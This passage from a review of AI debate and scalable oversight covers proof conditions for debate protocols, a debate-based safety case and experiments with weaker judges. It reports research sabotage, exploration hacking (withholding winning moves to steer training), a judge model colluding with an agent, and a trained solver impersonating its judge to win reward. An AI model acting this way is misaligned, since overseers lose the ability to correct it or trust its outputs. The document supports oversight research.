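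Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. The argument with ten necessary parts has ρ = 10. Their own example is a drug that two thirds of published studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, which gives ρ = 4. They increase the rewards by a factor of ρ at each level to compensate for small errors that grow into large ones.

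The theorem also requires provability, meaning that the prover has to know the correct answer to every subclaim it might have to defend. Irving explains in an online forum comment why stability alone isn't enough. Someone could rewrite a problem algebraically so that there is always plenty of independent evidence, but a debater who understood the original problem might not be able to answer questions about the rewritten one.

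If both conditions hold and training reaches an equilibrium, the prover answers correctly at least 1 − 5ε of the time. With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, a guarantee of 90% correct answers allows each condition to fail on only about 8 questions in 100,000. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in the main theorem, caused by how the first version defined stability.

When stability fails, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, so the protocol remains safe. But it becomes less useful because it also rejects some correct arguments, much as the evidence threshold in AEGIS-D does.

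Prover-estimator debate is poorly suited to long mathematical proofs. If a proof needs all of its 1,000 steps, halving it repeatedly gives ρ = 2 and ten levels, and the honest prover's guaranteed reward falls to 1/2,048. To keep a dishonest prover's reward below that, the estimator needs effort that, under the theorem's bound, grows with the square of 2,048, or about 4 million. Checking all 1,000 steps would be less work. The method saves work on arguments that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence, as in medicine or law. Doubly-efficient debate is a better fit for a proof that someone can write out in full.

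### What a safety case would have to show

A debate protocol with a good equilibrium doesn't make any particular AI system safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what a safety case would need if it relied mainly on debate.

Their setting is an AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman agent for its own research, and the danger is that the agent sabotages this research, for example by reporting false results. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection, in sessions of perhaps 12 hours that replace one or two weeks of human work. It then hands over something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The company would have to establish four claims:

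| Claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play | The model may avoid strategies that it doesn't want training to reinforce |
| Debaters who play this well give mostly correct answers | Obfuscated arguments, unstable arguments and systematic errors by the judges |
| The error rate stays low once the agent is in use | The agent meets situations that differ from its training |
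| The setting can tolerate the errors that remain | Several small errors could add up to a disaster |

Debate itself only has to make the second claim true. Buhl and colleagues compare its results with those of a hypothetical process, too long to carry out, that would explore every argument and counterargument and ask a judge about each. A good protocol should reach the same answers by following one branch of the argument. But the full process could also be wrong. A debater might use a term in different senses in different branches, and a judge who sees only one branch would miss it. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. There may also be truths that nobody can argue for step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running.

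Random errors by the human judges should average out over training, but shared human biases won't. A model would stand in for the judges most of the time, so the company would also have to show that this model doesn't misrepresent their judgments, perhaps by colluding with the agent.

The largest gap is in the claim about training. A model that can detect it is in training might deliberately never try a certain winning objection, to keep people from learning of it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The training scores would level off just as they do when a model has nothing left to learn. Buhl and colleagues suggest some tests, such as freezing one debater and training its opponent further to see whether the frozen one's reward drops, but they say nobody yet knows how to reliably rule it out.

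While the agent was in use, the company would keep running debates on its answers and actions and retraining it on the results. This works only when stakes are low, meaning that the agent can't do much harm between updates. For the final paper, the company would run several debates and use the paper only if it passed them all, though mistakes shared across the debates would make this check weaker.

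Buhl and colleagues don't believe that anyone could make a strong case of this kind today.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

Experts disagree about how much these gaps matter. In August 2026, Irving, by then chief scientist at a new organisation called Resolution, debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The forum user gustaf (2026) published the text in *Transcript*. They began by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject, while the listener raised or lowered a hand to show how much he disagreed. Yudkowsky opened with the view that superalignment, which means making AI safe when it is far more capable than people, is more or less beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled that he strongly disagreed.

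This claim is about institutions as much as methods, so a theorem about a protocol can't refute it. A company would have to establish all four claims in the table, probably while competing with others. Irving and his co-authors concede in their safety case that this isn't possible yet.

The best argument for the more hopeful view, also from the same paper, is that developers don't have to define or detect scheming, which is a vague notion, to rule out exploration hacking. They only need evidence that the model isn't passing up reward, which is a much better-defined research problem. Buhl and colleagues add that partial progress would be useful even if AI systems end up doing most of the later alignment research, because people will need ways to judge what those systems propose.

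That argument depends on having a reward worth maximising, so obfuscated arguments remain a concern. Irving says that later experiments on scalable oversight have lacked the statistical power to detect them. It is therefore little reassurance that they haven't caused trouble in recent work, and he hopes for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to provoke such arguments.

### Why the guarantees don't cover a prompted panel

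None of these guarantees applies to a system like AEGIS-D, in which five copies of one model follow instructions and vote. The use of copies isn't the reason, since Irving and colleagues planned from the start to train a model by having it debate itself, and the proof for prover-estimator debate builds the estimator out of calls to the prover.

The theorems describe debaters that play well because they have been trained with a reward for winning. Telling a model to look for errors without that training comes nowhere near producing such a debater. Asking it for probabilities also doesn't make it equivalent to the estimator in the 2025 protocol, whose probabilities have to hold up against a prover that gains from every mistake in them.

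The panel also has no judge outside the model. In each of the protocols, a dispute ends with a human judgement that the theory treats as reliable, at least on average, whereas AEGIS-D settles it by counting GPT-5.2's own assessments. If all five agents accept the same false step, there is no dispute to narrow down.

An untrained critic's silence is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct. After training, doubly-efficient debate works without human judges, and the system accepts an answer if the opponent raises no objection. This is reasonable if the opponent has learned to find whatever errors there are, but an untrained critic may be silent only because the check was too hard to finish.

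Developers can still borrow the techniques. A prompted system can make a solver commit to intermediate results, narrow a disagreement to one line, and put the same question to a fresh copy that hasn't seen the debate. Developers would have to measure how much this helps. Cross-examination can't expose a misconception that every copy shares.

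## Experiments with judges weaker than the debaters

A judge can be weaker than the debaters in two ways. It may lack information they have, such as the text of a story they are arguing about (the information gap), or it may see everything they see but be worse at working out the answer (the reasoning gap). This distinction explains much of the disagreement between experiments on judged debate.

Debate has an obvious use when there is an information gap, because the debaters can quote what the judge hasn't read. Verifying a candidate solution usually involves a reasoning gap, where the judge has the whole problem and solution but reasons less well than the debaters and needs help to notice a mistake.

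Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer to the judge without an opponent. Some also test a judge who hears no arguments. This second comparison matters because a one-sided argument can make a judge less accurate, so debate may outperform consultancy without making the judge more accurate than it would be with no arguments.

### The experiments of 2024

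In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues tested judges who had less information than the debaters. The debaters had read a story and could support their claims with checked quotations, while the judge saw only the question and the arguments. Judges were most accurate after a debate, less accurate after consultancy and least accurate with no arguments. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after a debate. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

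In the same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* to model judges that had the same information as the debaters but were weaker at reasoning. The judges answered questions in subjects such as mathematics and logic. Debate was slightly better than consultancy, but in one set of tests only one of four judge models did better with debate than alone. More persuasive debaters no longer made the judges more accurate. Other researchers repeated the test on grade-school mathematics with four judges and seven debaters, and got much the same result.

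### A proposer, a critic and a judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied the reasoning gap again with newer models. In their proposer-critic debate, a strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. The critic, the same model with different instructions, reads it and decides whether to agree. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

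The critic can agree with the solution, and its instructions warn that it loses if it objects to one the judge finds correct. In most earlier experiments, one debater had to defend a wrong answer. The consultancy baseline doesn't assign a wrong answer either, since the proposer defends a solution it wrote itself.

The first tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Only an exact match counts as correct. The reasoning gap between debater and judge was widest on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. On code, Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% and its judge, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 65.2%.

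Elasky and colleagues score the judges with macro-F1. For either verdict, the F1 score works like F2 but gives precision (P) and recall (R) equal weight:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". A judge that nearly always gives the same verdict gets a low macro-F1. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 37.8.

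The table gives macro-F1 for the five pairs of models. The critic's scores follow from its published error rates.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Judge sees solution only | Judge with consultancy | Judge with debate | Critic's own verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 85.6 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 | 89.8 |
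| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 | 74.1 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 | 73.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 | 73.5 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for the larger Qwen pair, Gemini and Opus, but the two did not differ reliably for gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pair. For the larger Qwen pair, a simpler judge prompt improved the judge's performance under consultancy and reduced the gain to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more robust estimate.

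Most of the improvement came from fewer false acceptances. As a share of all solutions, they fell from 16.0% to 8.7% for the larger Qwen pair, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus. These shares are low partly because most of the solutions were correct. After a debate, the judges still accepted about 33%, 22% and 47% of the wrong solutions, respectively. False rejections were already rare and didn't increase.

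Macro-F1 could favour debate unfairly, because judges say "correct" more often after consultancy. A commenter on the researchers' forum post pointed out that this bias would give a lower macro-F1 score even if the verdicts were random. Elasky and colleagues replied that debate also raised plain accuracy, by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus. They also calculated that random verdicts with the same bias would produce a macro-F1 difference of only about one point on the larger Qwen pair. The choice of measure therefore affects the size of the gains but doesn't account for them.

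### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

The table supports the condition about the critic. Where debate helped, the critic scored 12 to 20 points higher than a judge who saw only the solution. The smaller Qwen critic was level with its judge, and the gpt-oss critic was worse. Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough for debate to help.

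To find out whether judges checked the critic's claims, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts and record how the judge reached its verdict. Judges that benefited from debate had done their own checking in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts, whatever the format. For correct verdicts by the other two judges, the rate was lower after debate than after consultancy: 31% versus 82% for gpt-oss-20B, and 53% versus 67% for Qwen3-4B. No person has checked a sample of these labels, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact rates.

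In one programming problem, checking helped the judge reject a wrong program. The task was to build a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. The proposer's program reported that this was impossible only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs, which all worked, and accepted the program. After the critic explained the correct minimum, the judge tried a three-node case that neither debater had used. The program built a tree with a total of 5 when the input required a smaller total, so the judge rejected it.

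The gpt-oss judge wrongly dismissed a similar objection. A program gave the wrong output when n = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge then claimed in a table that the program had a special rule for n = 0, which it did not, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Critics can mislead judges too. In another programming problem, the critic traced a correct program without decreasing one variable after each step, and so got the wrong output. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the same trace. Critics rejected correct solutions more often on code (3.0% to 10.7% of all cases) than on the puzzles (0.8% to 1.7%), perhaps because a false program trace is harder to spot than a rule that contradicts the example grids.

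Even the judges that did well may have depended more on the critic than their written checks suggest. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update, reports that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. This is partly because critics make mistakes on harder questions. Still, Elasky and colleagues now think much of the benefit comes from the critic's better judgment, and that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" it.

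The scores also support this. After a debate, each judge that benefited scored within about three points of the critic, so adopting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. That would defeat the purpose of oversight, which is to avoid having to take a strong model's word. These critics had no reason to mislead the judge, so the experiment can't show how well a judge would handle one that did. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also made this objection and called the method a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate.

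Five pairs are also too few to establish the two conditions. Neither condition held for gpt-oss or the smaller Qwen pair, so the data can't show whether a good critic would help a judge that doesn't check, or whether a mediocre critic would help a careful judge. The debaters and judge always came from the same model family and may share blind spots. The tests on gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pair could also have missed a real gain of up to about three to five points.

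### What the extra speeches and computation add

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first assessment. For the three pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of solutions whether or not it saw the later speeches. Leaving out those speeches roughly halves the cost. With Opus, a full debate cost about $1.55 per puzzle and a single critique about $0.76, assuming the solution already existed.

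More text doesn't explain the gain either, at least on code. In a control experiment, two consultants independently wrote solutions and defended them, and the judge assessed both. For the larger Qwen pair, adding the second consultant raised macro-F1 by 2.1 points, which could be due to chance. For the smaller pair, it lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points. The second consultant gave the judge more arguments in defense of a solution but no independent check of it. Elasky and colleagues call this control preliminary and didn't run it on the puzzles. The control also doesn't cover other uses of the same amount of computation, such as a vote among several of the judge's verdicts.

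A stronger judge removed most of debate's advantage over consultancy. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the 35B model as judge, the score after consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while the score after debate hardly changed, at 83.7. The gain from debate therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be chance. A developer who trusts the stronger model can get most of the benefit by making it the judge. Debate is more useful when only the weaker model is trusted, provided that the strong critic is honest.

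### Less benefit in mathematics

The June update adds three pairs tested on competition mathematics:

| Debaters | Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points for the larger Qwen pair and 6.4 points for gpt-oss, and Elasky and colleagues count both as successes. But all three judges did worse with consultancy than with the solution alone. Compared with the solution alone, full debate gained 4.9 points for the larger Qwen pair, made no real difference for gpt-oss and lost 5.0 points for the smaller Qwen pair. The researchers read transcripts and found that a proposer defending its own solution often persuaded the judge to accept a wrong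 one.

These scores also depend only on the final answer. In a pilot debate about an inequality, the critic accepted the most important step without verifying it, but the final answer happened to be correct, so the test would count accepting the solution as a success.

Wrong labels can distort the results even more. In earlier debates about Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, the judge's false acceptance rate appeared to be 90%, compared with 30% when it saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faults in the benchmark. One task used a date range that included both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten values, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten values, and the judge rightly approved them, but these approvals counted as false acceptances. An automated review found at least one problem in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

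### People judging claims about COVID-19

Human judges usually face both an information gap and a reasoning gap. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. The participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks. They gave verdicts before and after taking part in a debate or a consultancy session.

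GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It had reference sources that it could cite, and the participants could ask questions. The consultant argued for the correct answer about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind:

| Participants | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
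| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate led by ten points overall. Among sceptical participants alone, the lead of 4.7 points could be chance.

Much of the difference came from how easily a consultant could mislead people. When participants started with the right answer and a consultant argued against it, only 49% still had the right answer at the end. In a debate, the other side defended it. Among people with mainstream views, verdicts changed from correct to wrong in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Debate also left people's confidence better matched to their accuracy.

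### People and models judging the same topics

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger comparison, with five experiments on 507 people and more than 40 experiments on models. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both sides. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

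Each participant judged only one debate, so lessons from one debate could not affect the next. About half began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. The five experiments covered consultancy, debate, debate followed by a question about a related subject, discussion among people after a debate, and discussion between a person and two models.

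Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after an ordinary debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. Carro and colleagues found the rise under debate statistically significant, but the debate group began well below 50%, so even random guessing on the second attempt would have raised its score. The published percentages fit 53 correct answers from 92 people after debate and 39 from 80 after consultancy. Random guessing would produce at least 53 correct answers out of 92 about 9% of the time, and the difference between debate and consultancy could also easily be due to chance.

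The corrections may carry over to related subjects, but the evidence is weak. When the final question concerned a different aspect of the same topic, 58.4% of participants answered correctly, which wasn't reliably better than guessing.

Judges' confidence ratings and group voting were more useful. Across the debate and human-discussion experiments, 61.3% of verdicts after debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. The accuracy of group votes, which combined individual verdicts weighted by confidence, rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

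Results for the model judges depended on the model. In some tests, Carro and colleagues used the judge's instructions to give it a true or false general belief, with equal numbers of each. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change:

| Judge | No added belief: before → after debate | Added belief: before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
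| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |

The paper's title is therefore too broad, since debate did help some models. Without an added belief, all five models were also far more accurate than the people, both before and after the debate. The models probably knew many of the facts from training and had little room to improve. The three small open-weight models did worse, and all became less accurate after a debate. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

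The tests with added beliefs are hard to interpret. The judge had instructions to answer from a given point of view but to revise it if the debate provided strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have been unconvinced, or it may have been playing the role it was assigned. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that no experts in the ten fields checked their statements.

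### Where the experiments agree and conflict

Most of these results fit the idea that debate helps when it gives the judge something they can use and don't already have. The judges in both human studies lacked facts that the debaters could supply. The larger Qwen, Gemini and Opus judges lacked the critic's ability to find mistakes. By contrast, most of the larger models in the study by Carro and colleagues already knew the answers.

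Another important difference is whether debaters were assigned sides. Carro and colleagues required one debater to argue for the false statement, so the judge always heard a competent case for it. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic gave its own opinion, so a judge could do well by following the critic. That strategy doesn't work when sides are assigned, because each answer has one debater arguing for it and the judge has to choose between them. The gains from proposer-critic debate may therefore shrink a great deal when a debater has to defend something false.

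The results for small models are harder to reconcile with Elasky and colleagues' explanation. Claude Opus 4.5, the debater, surely had much more knowledge of the topics than Gemma-3-4B, yet the judge got worse. Elasky and colleagues could answer that a judge this weak can't check the arguments it is given. This is plausible, but then their explanation can't predict whether debate will help a judge until that judge's behavior has been measured.

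Results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, also differ between the two studies of factual claims. Rahman and colleagues found that it reached 70.7% accuracy after debates about COVID-19, 19 points higher than after consultancy. In the later study, its accuracy fell after a debate. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the first study compared debate with consultancy and the later one compared it with the model's own first answer. A poor consultancy score could account for much of the 19-point lead. The COVID-19 debaters also had sources to cite. GPT-4o judged debates between copies of itself in the COVID-19 study, so Qwen was the only model judge clearly weaker than the debaters.

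Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had already seen debate reduce accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters or much weaker than them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best with an intermediate capability gap between debaters and judge. Their human results don't fit this neatly, since the gap between Opus 4.5 and a layperson is presumably large. But people and small models also differ in many other ways, and none of these studies varied the gap while holding everything else constant.

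*Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compares four games between an overseer and a stronger model. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate for a given skill gap between the two, but all four became less reliable as the stronger model improved.

### Training on the verdicts

All of these experiments test judges on solutions or claims that don't change in response to the judge. A model in training can learn to exploit the judge, so debate could improve verdicts in these experiments and still fail as a source of reward.

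*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters and measured the judge's accuracy. Accuracy rose by four percentage points after debate training, which did not use correct answers as a reward. Training consultants to be more persuasive brought no such improvement.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper substitute for training, in which a model writes many solutions and a program picks the one the judge prefers. If picking from more solutions leads to higher scores from the judge but less accurate answers, training against that judge would probably have the same effect. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took more than 50,000 model calls and cost about $500, so their main test covered only 28 questions.

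On programming problems, selecting solutions with the judge alone made them more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on programming and grid puzzles, but lowered it on formal proofs. Selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference compared with using ordinary ones. This might mean an untrained critic is good enough, but the method couldn't detect small effects. The judge also had to answer with a single token, and the debaters couldn't reason before writing.

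Kenton and colleagues then trained a model on debate verdicts in the 2026 experiment where a solver and a critic learned together. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of the mathematics problems itself. The model started slightly below this level but soon passed it, which created a reasoning gap between the model and the judge.

By 60% of the way through training without a critic, almost all the solver's solutions contained comments impersonating the judge. Over the whole run, the judge's visible replies also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became more superficial. With a critic, the judge kept going through the solutions step by step.

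Here, when the judge was made very weak, letting the solver rebut the critic kept the verdicts accurate for longer and led to a more accurate solver. With the normal judge, the extra round made no difference, which matches what Elasky and colleagues found with their better judges. But their weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, didn't benefit from later speeches either, so a rebuttal doesn't reliably make up for a weak judge.

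Instructions to mislead had little lasting effect on the solver. In one test, the researchers told it to give wrong answers but rewarded it for convincing the judge that its answers were right. Its accuracy started much lower than without the instruction but eventually peaked at a similar level, because solving the problem was an easier way to earn the reward. This is a mild test, since a model that has learned a hidden goal may be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

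Kenton and colleagues also found that a critic learned to classify solutions accurately when they used known answers to reward it for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the critic struggled to learn from the judge because the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too inconsistent.
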